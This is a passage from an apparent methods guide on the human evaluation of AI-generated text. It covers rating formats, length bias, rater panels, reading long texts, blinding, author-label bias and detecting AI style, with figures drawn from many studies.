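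To test whether length affected the choice, the team kept the excellent texts and had the model rewrite each weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent text by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the rewrite had about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change. The figure would have stayed near 70% if length had made no difference, and fallen to about 30% if the lawyers had cared only about length.

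Yang, Chen and colleagues express this with two equations:

share before = 50% + Q + L

share after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. Half the drop gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. About 66% of the original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. This estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 94%.

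The calculation assumes that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else. But a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and risks, and so deserve to win. The rewritten texts may also have become better or worse in other ways. The experiment shows that preferences depended heavily on which text was longer, but it cannot separate a bias towards length from a preference for what the extra words contained.

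With length balanced, the model's estimate is that lawyers would pick the excellent text 57% of the time. This is not far above the 54% for rubrics, so much of the advantage of pairwise comparison may come from length. This is uncertain because the team did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. They also acknowledge that the lawyers may have been faster with pairs partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length. Less than two minutes is a short time to compare two legal documents, although each text appeared in two of a lawyer's three pairs and needed a full reading only once.

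The influence of length varies between datasets. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, human raters preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, in 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. Researchers should at least report how often the longer text was preferred.

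There are two other reasons not to treat JudgmentBench as a general verdict against rubrics. First, the quality levels came from prompts that raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real texts are often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow, which makes an overall choice between them harder. Second, the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the text intended to be better in only 55.7% of pairs. This is a small sample, but the most experienced lawyers may not have shared the idea of excellence used in the prompts.

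Second, the rubrics were ready-made and had not been designed to detect these six qualities. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items corresponded to one of the six, but mostly to completeness. A rubric that rarely gives points for depth or nuance will miss differences in them. Rubrics designed for all six qualities might have done much better.

### Crowdworkers and short answers

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) found that pairwise comparison also had an advantage with untrained raters. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and writes an answer based on them. Their dataset, CrowdRAG-25, includes six answers to each of 65 queries, three written by people and three by the language model GPT-4o. Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs on seven questions, such as which was easier to follow and which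 covered more aspects of the topic. Five raters compared each pair, giving 47,320 judgments in total.

Agreement was low at first, with an average alpha of .19. The team then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to .41. Removing people who disagree with the others is bound to raise agreement, so the increase alone is weak evidence. But when other workers scored single answers on four-point scales, alpha was only .21 even after the same correction, though that comparison used just 47 answers.

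In about a fifth of the pairs, the two texts were so similar that the five crowdworkers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and could not agree either (alpha .03). Low agreement can therefore mean that the texts are about equally good. The crowdworkers also tended to avoid the neutral option, which made the disagreement look worse.

The comparisons cost roughly $9 per answer and the scores $4, based on the totals that Gienapp and colleagues report. The answers were also only about 250 words long, so raters could easily read two side by side.

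Raters choosing between two texts can judge them on separate criteria. In one study, the answers that crowdworkers found easier to follow were often not the ones they thought covered more ground; the rank correlation between the two criteria was .20 or less. The researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to rank the six answers to each query, then gave the best 6 points and the worst 1. For overall quality, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.2 and the human ones 2.8. These scores are relative, so the averages could have been the same if all six answers had been twice as good.

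### What scores offer

A researcher who needs to know whether a report is good enough to publish needs scores. Scores for separate criteria also show what to fix, as they did for the council's briefing. Raters can later score a new system's texts on the same scale without rereading the old ones, but the old and new scores are comparable only if the raters are equally severe.

An overall preference cannot replace these separate scores, as *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found with long research reports. Five experts read three reports per question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals. In some rounds they also judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations. In one of these rounds, an automatic measure of coverage agreed with the experts' coverage ratings on 58% of pairs, but with their overall preferences on only 25%.

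The experts also had different priorities. One tended to prefer the reports they had rated relevant and complete, while another gave more weight to citations. In the main part of the study, two experts judged each set of reports and agreed on 55% of pairs. If one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner, that counted as disagreement. The experts agreed more often when the systems differed more in quality.

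Scoring may have another advantage when the judges are LLMs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues told LLM judges to consider only instruction following. Assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed the judges more when they chose between two texts than when they scored one at a time.

### Which format to choose

Pairwise comparison is the better choice when the aim is to find out which of a few systems writes better, and when good raters can recognise quality but would struggle to define it beforehand. The texts should be short enough for a rater to read two in one sitting. Both texts in a pair should answer the same request. They should also be similar in length, or each system should produce the longer text about equally often. If the two texts in many pairs may be equally good, raters need a tie option. With three to five systems and texts of manageable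 length, ranking gives the same information as pairwise comparison with less reading.

Likert scales are better when the researcher wants to find faults or needs an absolute standard. They are especially suitable if every rater can score every text, because a harsh rater then lowers all the systems' scores alike. A 0 to 100 scale makes sense when the texts are close in quality and raters have examples of very high-scoring and very low-scoring texts. Such examples are easier to find for translations than for stories.

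A points-based rubric suits requests with separate requirements, like the council's. The JudgmentBench results are a good reason to test the rubric first on a few texts whose ranking by quality is already clear. If the better texts do not score higher, the rubric needs revision before anyone uses it to compare systems.

Researchers can also combine formats, which takes longer but is often worth it for long texts. Hwang and colleagues had experts judge each report on separate criteria and then award the medals. A set of three reports took about 90 minutes, compared with 45 to 50 for medals alone.

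## Who rates, and how much of a long text they read

An expert in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed about 90 minutes to judge three research reports. Few teams can pay for hundreds of sessions like that, so most hire cheaper raters or give each rater less to read. Both choices change what researchers can conclude from the ratings.

### Crowdworkers, then and now

For years, many researchers recruited cheap raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a fee. Around 2020, several studies gave them reason to doubt the results. Ippolito and colleagues (2019) gave workers a task about filling gaps in stories and hid one check question among eleven. *COMPASS* (2022) reports that the workers did little better than chance on that question.

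*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes two more studies. Clark and colleagues, in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), found that Mechanical Turk raters were more likely to judge a generated text by its form than by its content. Karpinska and colleagues (2021) studied Mechanical Turk ratings of stories, and the survey cites them as evidence that it now took experts, such as English teachers, to tell generated text from human writing. The teachers' success shows that there was a difference the crowdworkers missed.

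The choice of platform could reverse a result. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that writes stories of about 3,500 words from a detailed outline. In preliminary experiments, workers on Mechanical Turk took 70% to 80% of the stories for human work, while workers on Surge AI took only 30%. The main experiments compared only machine-written stories, so the Mechanical Turk workers were probably wrong far more often. But a low figure doesn't prove careful reading, since a rater who assumed every story was machine-written would score 0%.

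The team dropped the question and moved its ratings to Surge AI. Raters agreed more than in the team's previous study, but their task had also become narrower, so the change of platform may explain only part of the increase.

These figures come from models that are long out of date, so the percentages are out of date too. Recruitment has also changed. On Prolific, a newer platform, researchers can select raters by education, country of birth and record on earlier tasks. A new risk is that raters let a chatbot do the work. Some readers have become better at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in 2025 that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can spot it accurately. Recent evidence suggests that general readers may now prefer AI text, which would be a bigger change.

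### Trained writers and general readers on the same excerpts

It is hard to tell how much the panel matters when every study uses its own texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had two very different panels judge the same pairs of texts. One was made up of 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), usually the highest degree in creative writing. The other had 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited through Prolific.

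The texts were excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, three MFA writers each wrote an excerpt. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt.

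The team then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on the author's complete works, except the passages on which the writing task was based. Each version wrote one excerpt, which the team paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, adding 90 pairs.

Raters saw the excerpts in random order and did not know who or what had written them. To judge quality, they read the two excerpts and chose the better written one. To judge style, they also read a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt that captured its style better. They could not choose a tie. Three MFA writers, none of whom had written the human excerpt, and about 20 general readers judged every pair on each question.

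| Excerpts and question | MFA writers who chose AI | Kappa | General readers who chose AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 29% | .58 | 51% | .10 |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | .41 | 57% | .08 |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 74% | .54 | 80% | .26 |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 58% | .67 | 70% | .12 |

Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the preferences mainly as odds ratios, which make them look larger. For the MFA writers' choices on style after fine-tuning, the odds ratio is 8.16, which sounds like eight choices out of nine. But the paper gives the matching probability as .74. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice these are mirror images, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds:

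odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

With p = .74, this is 2.85 squared, or about 8.1. Applying the same formula in reverse to the published odds ratios gives the table's percentages for the prompted models.

With ordinary prompting, the MFA writers judged that people wrote better than these models, and the general readers judged the opposite. A team that had hired only one of the panels would have reached a conclusion that the other panel contradicted.

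The general readers also hardly agreed among themselves. Over 2,850 choices, their 57% preference is still well above the 50% that random clicking would have given, but one general reader's choice barely helps predict another's. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because tastes in literature vary. Careless reading would also lower agreement, and kappa cannot distinguish between the two causes.

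The MFA writers' results on quality after fine-tuning are instructive for a different reason. Their choices split 58 to 42, which might look like indifference. But their kappa rose to .67, so they largely agreed about which pairs the AI had won and which it had lost. (On style, their agreement fell slightly.)

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that the trained writers disliked. Before fine-tuning, they chose an excerpt less often the more strongly Pangram, an AI detector, flagged it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. The effect was much weaker among general readers. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%, and cliché density accounted for almost none of the effect.

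The table makes the reversal look clearer than it is. The fine-tuned excerpts imitated 30 authors and came from one model, while the prompted ones imitated 50 authors and came from three. Raters preferred the AI excerpt on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, but each of those results depends on a single AI excerpt. The MFA writers were also judging work by their peers, who shared their training and tastes. A 450-word excerpt can show a writer's voice but is too short to show whether a plot is coherent.

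### Panel, texts or models

More than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in The New York Times in 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI passages, which is close to the result from the much smaller Prolific panel.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, got a very different result. They had 18 trained raters compare 100 pairs of film-style plots and choose the more creative one. Each pair had one plot by a language model and one by a person. At least two raters judged each pair, and the human plot won in 88 pairs.

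Lu and colleagues' 88% is based on majority verdicts, while the MFA writers' 73% for prompted models is based on individual choices, which explains some of the gap. If each of three raters picks the human text 73% of the time, the majority can pick it in as many as 82% of pairs.

Raters in the two studies also judged different things. Lu and colleagues told raters to consider how predictable the plot was and how original its events were. In Chakrabarty's study, the instructions fixed the content, so neither the human writers nor the models had to invent a plot. A model that writes smooth sentences but predictable stories would do well with Chakrabarty's raters and badly with Lu's. The human plots in Lu's study also had an advantage, because they included summaries of real films, whose stories professionals had presumably worked on for months. The AI plots came from a dataset published in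 2024, so the models that wrote them were not current.

The two studies differ in their panels, texts, models and questions, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the gap between them. The excerpt study does allow a rough estimate of the panel's effect. With the same texts, replacing the MFA writers with general readers raised the AI's share on quality from 27% to 57%. Keeping the MFA writers and fine-tuning the model on an author's life's work raised it from 27% to 58%, so the choice of panel mattered about as much as the fine-tuning.

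The choice of raters should therefore depend on the claim being tested. A publisher who wants to know what the public will enjoy needs general readers, and training them to notice clichés would spoil the test. Testing whether a model writes as well as professionals requires raters who know what professionals aim for.

### Students, specialists and the study's own authors

Researchers at universities can easily recruit students, who can learn a long set of guidelines. Lu and colleagues used six graduate students for a separate check of their data, with 30 pairs each from creative writing, practical problem-solving and research papers. The students agreed with the existing labels in 73% of cases. For the research papers, they read the introductions and chose the one that contributed more to its field, while the label recorded whether a conference had accepted the paper. Even raters with excellent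 English can hardly judge contributions to a field they don't work in.

Specialists are the only sensible choice when the mistakes are in the content. They may still disagree about what matters. One of Hwang's experts cared more about citations, for example, and another about coverage. Even experienced specialists may disagree with the researcher. In the JudgmentBench study, the most senior lawyers chose the text meant to be better only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

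Expert raters are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the MFA writers $75 for every ten judgments of quality and $100 for every ten of style, which comes to $12,600 for the 1,440 expert judgments. They paid the general readers about $15 an hour. If a general reader needs six minutes to read two excerpts and explain the choice, one judgment costs $1.50, a fifth of what an expert judgment of quality costs.

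Researchers who rate the texts themselves know what each criterion is supposed to mean. That helped Macocco's team notice that explaining the word "belief" is a poor answer to "Explain a belief". But researchers also know which system they hope will win. Hiding the source of each text helps only if they can't recognise their own system's style, and after months of reading its output they probably can. Friends and colleagues are only slightly more independent. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) thank several people for rating texts, two of whom also commented on the manuscript.

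| Raters | What they tend to notice | Cost | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers and crowdworkers | Whether the text is pleasant and easy to read | About $15 an hour | Judging form over content, skimming |
| Students | What the guidelines tell them to look for | Moderate, plus training time | Guessing when the subject is unfamiliar |
| Domain experts | Wrong facts, missing arguments | High | Applying private priorities |
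| Professional writers | Clichés, voice, borrowed style | $7.50 to $10 per pair of short excerpts | Taking the taste of their profession for everyone's |
| The study's authors | Fine distinctions between criteria | Their own time | Seeing what they expect to see |

### Whole texts

At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word briefing takes eight minutes to read and a 55,000-word story takes 3 hours and 40 minutes. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages, with five stories for each method and length. The 100-page stories were between 50,000 and 60,000 words long. Reading all twenty of them once would take one person about 73 hours and a panel of three 220 hours in total, not including the time needed to score them.

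Rating whole texts is still the most direct way to find out whether a long text is coherent from beginning to end. But after four hours, a rater may have forgotten the detail on page 6 that page 90 contradicts. It helps if raters take notes while reading and give local scores, such as fluency, after each chapter, so that only questions about the whole text are left for the end.

### Sampled passages

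Yang, Klein and colleagues gave raters passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words instead of complete stories "to decrease noise". Each comparison used two passages that different systems had written for the same point in the outline, and three raters judged every pair. The raters found 67.6% of the new system's passages coherent, compared with 45.1% for the best earlier system.

But when the researchers looked at complete stories themselves, they found that characters sometimes changed name or gender, and that both systems still had problems with consistency over long stretches of text. A rater who sees only one passage can miss such changes.

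The arithmetic of sampling explains why. Suppose 10 pages of a 100-page story contain clumsy sentences, and a rater reads 10 pages at random. The chance that at least one clumsy page is among them is about 67%. Now suppose that page 12 contradicts page 80. The rater can find this only if both pages are in the sample:

10/100 × 9/99 ≈ 0.9%

Reading half the story would raise this to only about 25%. Sampling can therefore give a fair picture of fluency, and of coherence from sentence to sentence if the passages are continuous, but it gives almost no information about rare contradictions between distant pages. More raters don't solve the problem if each reads a different small sample, because no one person sees both pages.

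Franca and Tong study diffusion language models, which refine many positions in a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Nine raters compared the first 35 words of texts from 12 models and from real web pages, and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent opening. The complete texts were 1,024 tokens long, or roughly 800 words, so raters saw less than a twentieth of each.

The openings used in the 300 valid comparisons required about an hour and a half of reading in total, shared among nine people. The complete texts would have required about 32 hours. Franca and Tong say they kept the openings short to protect raters' pace and attention, and that the method is "naturally blind to long-range narrative coherence".

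How much the raters read may have affected the ranking. They placed two of the models above the real text, while four LLM judges who read the complete texts all put the real text first. Both the judges and the amount read differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length, and the human ranking is rough because it rests on only 41 to 49 comparisons per source. Still, the result is what one would expect if the models could write a convincing opening but became less coherent later.

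### Checking a text piece by piece

Raters can also read everything but judge it in small units. In *LongEval* (2023), Krishna and colleagues tested this for faithfulness, which means that a summary says nothing its source does not support. They first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation. Then, in experiments on stories and medical papers, they had raters judge smaller units such as clauses instead of the whole summary. The standard deviation between raters' faithfulness scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

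Judging each clause separately can reduce disagreement between raters. Suppose a summary has 40 clauses, two of which are false. One rater who gives an overall score might think the two errors forgivable and give 90 out of 100, while another might find them outrageous and give 50. If both mark each clause as true or false, both arrive at 95% unless they disagree about particular clauses, and a disagreement about one clause changes the score by only 2.5 points. The score no longer depends on how much each rater thinks an error should count. As with counted contradictions, someone still has to judge how serious each error is.

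Rating in small units can increase or reduce the raters' work. Forty judgments take longer than one, and each requires a search through the source. But Krishna and colleagues also wanted to reduce the workload without losing accuracy, and small units allow this because raters can check a random half of them. This works well when errors are frequent and independent of each other.

Checklists for instruction adherence work in a similar way. Yang, Klein and colleagues asked one rater whether each detailed event in the outline took place in the corresponding passage or the ones next to it. The rater answered yes for 58.5% of events with the full system, and for 37.8% without the component that keeps the writing close to the outline.

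Coherence across a whole text resists this treatment. The unit would have to be a pair of passages, and 100 pages make 4,950 pairs.

### When a model reads and people check

Ho and colleagues left most of the reading to two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which acted as editors and wrote critical comments on each story. The researchers then took a sample of 160 comments from each model, covering all four generation methods and both story lengths, and read the relevant part of the story to decide whether each comment was justified. They didn't know which method had produced the story or which model had written the comment. They agreed with 85.0% of Haiku's comments and 82.5% of GPT's, and with the reasoning behind a sample of the models' scores at similar rates.

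This saves time, since nobody has to read 55,000 words to check a remark about one scene. But it only tests the comments that the models made. If a model wrote 20 justified comments but missed a plot hole, such as the murderer being abroad on the night of the murder, agreement would still be 100%. A person would have to read at least a few stories without seeing the models' comments, then compare their own notes with them, to find such omissions.

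Seeing the comment first may also make it more convincing. A reader told that a chapter's ending is "abrupt" will probably find it somewhat abrupt. Mixing in plausible invented comments would show how readily the researchers agree with them.

The errors matter because Ho and colleagues ranked the methods by number of comments. For 20-page stories, their own method received an average of 84.0 comments and the best rival 104.9, about 25% more. When roughly one comment in six is unjustified, a gap of that size is reliable only if the unjustified comments are spread evenly across the methods. The paper reports agreement for each model but not for each method.

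### Training, attention checks, pay and fatigue

Training can be as simple as showing examples. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a study of methods for choosing a model's next word, showed raters on Mechanical Turk descriptions of the scale and several stories that met or failed the criteria. *TuringAdvice* (2020), which compared human and machine advice on personal problems, required workers to pass an exam first and gave them feedback afterwards.

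For long texts, a practice round is worth the time. The raters score two or three texts that are not part of the study and discuss where they differ, and the researcher rewrites any instruction that caused confusion. After that, the raters should work alone. If they keep comparing scores on the real texts, their agreement will rise whether or not the ratings get better. The agreement among the SummEval experts is open to this doubt.

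Attention checks catch people who don't read at all. *Locally Typical Sampling* included one in every task and discarded the answers of anyone who failed. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded raters who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. That cutoff is lenient, since two full-length excerpts contain 900 words, which take more than three minutes to read at a normal speed. Their more demanding check required raters to explain each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text. The team looked for explanations that were generic or contradicted the choice, and excluded people whose explanations were written by a chatbot.

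A good way to check whether raters have read a text of several thousand words is to ask about something that happens in the last third and can't be guessed from the opening. Excluding raters because they disagree with the majority is riskier, since it removes raters with unusual taste as well as careless ones.

Pay affects attention as well. *Locally Typical Sampling* paid $2 for a task with several stories, however long the rater took. A fixed fee gives raters a reason to skim, especially when the texts are long. *TuringAdvice* instead made sure that workers earned at least $15 an hour. A researcher can time a few careful readers and set the fee to match an hourly rate.

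Fatigue is harder to control. On average, an MFA writer in Chakrabarty's study made 51 comparisons, or as many as 58,000 words of reading. The writers worked in batches of ten, which allowed for breaks. Giving each rater the texts in a different random order keeps fatigue from harming the same system every time. To measure fatigue, a researcher can repeat an early text near the end, under a different title, and see whether the rater gives it the same score. Raters may recognise a long text when it is repeated, so a short extract is better for this test.

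## Hiding who wrote the text

Even a careful, well-paid rater may score a text differently after learning that a machine wrote it. Suppose the town council wants to know whether a language model writes better briefings than its own staff, and has 30 requests that both have answered. A colleague who will neither rate the briefings nor analyse the results can prepare them for blind rating:

1. Strip names and metadata. The colleague deletes bylines, dates, telling file names and the author field in each document, along with remarks that only a chatbot would make, such as an offer to revise the draft. Raters' opinions of AI, or of a particular member of staff, then have less chance to affect the scores.
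2. Make the formatting uniform. If one source always uses a certain font or leaves stray asterisks around its headings, raters will soon learn to spot it. They may also give higher scores to whatever looks more professional.
3. Assign random codes, such as K7 and R2. With codes like M1 to M30 and S1 to S30, a rater who recognised one of the model's briefings would know them all.
4. Randomise or counterbalance the order, so that neither source benefits from its place on the screen or in the reading sequence.
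5. Keep raters apart. Otherwise one rater who has recognised the model's style can unblind the whole panel, and a confident rater can pull the others' scores towards their own.
6. Hide automatic scores. A rater who sees that a program gave a briefing 8 out of 10 will tend to stay close to that number, and any agreement between the two would then prove little.
7. Keep the code key from the analyst. Someone who knows which briefings are the model's can, without meaning to, pick the rule for excluding careless raters that gives the expected result. The colleague can call the two groups P and Q, and reveal which is which once the analyst has settled the exclusions and the main comparison.

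Position matters most when raters choose between two texts. Elangovan and colleagues warn that the first text shown can shape the judgments that follow, so the same system should not always come first. Suppose raters pick the left-hand text 60% of the time when two briefings are equally good. If the model's briefing is always on the left, raters will prefer it in 60% of comparisons even if it is no better. Tossing a coin for each pair removes this advantage on average, but with 30 pairs, the model will still be on the left 20 or more times in about one study in twenty. Being on the left 20 times would give it an expected 53% of the choices. Counterbalancing puts it on the left exactly 15 times. When raters score one text at a time, a middling briefing can look worse right after an excellent one, so each rater should see the texts in a different random order.

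Making the formatting uniform can remove choices the writer made. If the model compared the council's three options in a table and the colleague turns everything into plain paragraphs, raters will see a dense run of figures and may mark down the report's organisation, even though real readers would have had the table. It seems better to standardise only what the writer did not choose, such as fonts and margins, and to keep headings, lists and tables. If these give away the source, raters who score fluency can get plain text while those who score organisation see the full layout. The second group will be less blind, but will rate the report as its readers would see it.

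### The same text with a different label

Researchers isolate the effect of a label by giving different people the same text and changing only what they say about its author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. 556 people read pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One group saw no labels and no mention of AI, one saw correct labels, and one saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

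| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Language models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted judgments by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among language models. The human label named Queneau, so his fame may account for part of the shift among people. Plain labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored") produced a similar bias, but Haverals and Martin tried them only on the language models.

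Ratings can also depend on how much of the work a label credits to AI, at least when the raters are AI models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), all six AI reviewers gave the same research papers lower average ratings when a statement said that AI had done all the work. None lowered its ratings significantly when the statement said that AI had only helped with the writing, coding or research.

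*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) has by far the most data on people, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Readers rated poems and stories lower when they believed that an AI had written them or helped to write them. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business puts the average drop at 6.2%. That would lower a score of 4.1 by about 0.25 points, which is most of the 0.3-point gap between two models that score 4.1 and 3.8.

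*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of the 3,590 participants were told to judge a text as art and others to judge qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups gave lower ratings to the text with the AI label, so more objective criteria did not prevent the bias.

Other studies found a smaller effect or none. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but the differences were not statistically significant. Readers did notice the label, as they guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labelled human and six when it was labelled AI. The study was too small to rule out a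 penalty for the AI label. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.64 for the human label's advantage, which includes a drop of 6.2%, or about 0.3 points.

Labels may affect what people say about a text more than what they do with it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the first part of a story by GPT-4. One group believed that the author Jason Brown had written it, and the other learned that it came from ChatGPT. The AI label lowered an index of quality ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. It did not significantly change how long people spent reading, or how much money or work they would give to read the ending. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found that messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written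 by AI, labeled as written by an expert, or unlabeled. Rating studies collect only what people say, so labels may still bias their results.

The effect may also disappear when raters can check a rule themselves. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contained nine. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people still chose GPT-4's version, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human. The numbers are small enough that the reversal could be chance, but the result suggests that a checklist of concrete requirements is less open to this bias than an overall impression of style.

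A label can shift scores without reversing a ranking. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of written advice whose true source and label varied separately. Labelling advice as human raised its average rating from 3.60 to 3.91. But advice written by a language model still averaged 4.05, compared with 3.46 for human advice, regardless of the label.

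### Recognising the source from the style

Removing the label works only if the text does not reveal who wrote it. Most texts reveal little to most readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Teachers do slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, reports that 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

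People who often write with language models can be far better at recognizing AI text than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine people read articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half from language models given the same titles and a target length. On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, without any training from the researchers.

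Those five judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong only once. A model had paraphrased some of the articles and written others with instructions to make them seem human. Individual readers were less reliable. One recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of those o1-pro wrote with instructions to make them seem human. Another mistook 30% of the human articles in one batch for AI writing.

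The experienced readers relied on formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers took a neutral tone or any fancy word as a sign of AI.

The 93% is probably close to an upper limit for an ordinary rating study. Russell and colleagues picked four of the five because they had similar backgrounds to the first, who had been almost perfect. All five were also looking for AI text, whereas a rater scoring coherence may not think about the source. But professional editors and writers, whose judgment a researcher may especially want, may be harder to blind because they are also likely to have experience with language models.

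Deleting a few words that models overuse would not hide who wrote a text. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories differ from human ones in their narrative choices, even when surface style is set aside. Raters can also ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of texts written entirely by AI and mistook one of 9,687 human texts for AI. Raters therefore need a clear instruction not to use AI tools, even to check a text.

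LLM judges are even harder to blind, because removing the names leaves enough information in a text to identify its source. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written each text, it was right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their results do not show whether a judge also identifies the source while scoring, when it has not been asked to.

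### When the rater built the system

Some studies hide the labels from a rater who already knows the systems well. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make chatbots write in a less recognisable style by altering their internal activity. To check results from an LLM judge, one of the paper's authors scored 60 pairs of texts for fluency and relevance. Each pair compared two of three versions of a model: the ordinary chatbot, the chatbot with the style removed, and the base model the chatbot was made from. The rater did not see which version had written which text, and each version appeared equally often on either side.

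The instructions, which are worth copying, told the rater not to try to identify the systems, not to let a guess influence the scores, and not to reward or penalise a text for seeming human. They also allowed equal scores and banned AI assistants, search engines and grammar checkers.

The paper discloses that the rater was one of its authors, who presumably knew the difference in style it studied well. In another part of the study, the detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of texts by ordinary chatbots and 9.2% of those by base models. Forty of the 60 pairs included a text by an ordinary chatbot, so the rater could probably guess the source in many of them. "Blind" here means only that the labels were hidden. With one rater, there is no second set of scores to show whether guessing affected the ratings, and having an outsider score even twenty pairs would have helped.

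### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking raters, once they have finished scoring, who wrote each text. Clinical trials do the same with patients, who guess whether they received the real treatment or a sham one. A common measure is the Bang index:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

Suppose raters give 100 answers about AI texts, of which 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are "don't know". The index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. Pure guesswork gives about 0, and an index of 1 means every answer was right. A value of 0.40 would result if 40% of the answers came from people who knew and the rest were "don't know" or guesses split evenly between right and wrong. With 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. It is usually wider in practice because each rater gives several answers.

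There is no agreed limit for successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, accepts values up to 0.30.

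Researchers need to calculate the index separately for AI and human texts, because the same 0.40 can mean different things. Here are two invented panels:

| Panel and texts | "AI" | "Human" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, AI texts | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Panel 1, human texts | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Panel 2, AI texts | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
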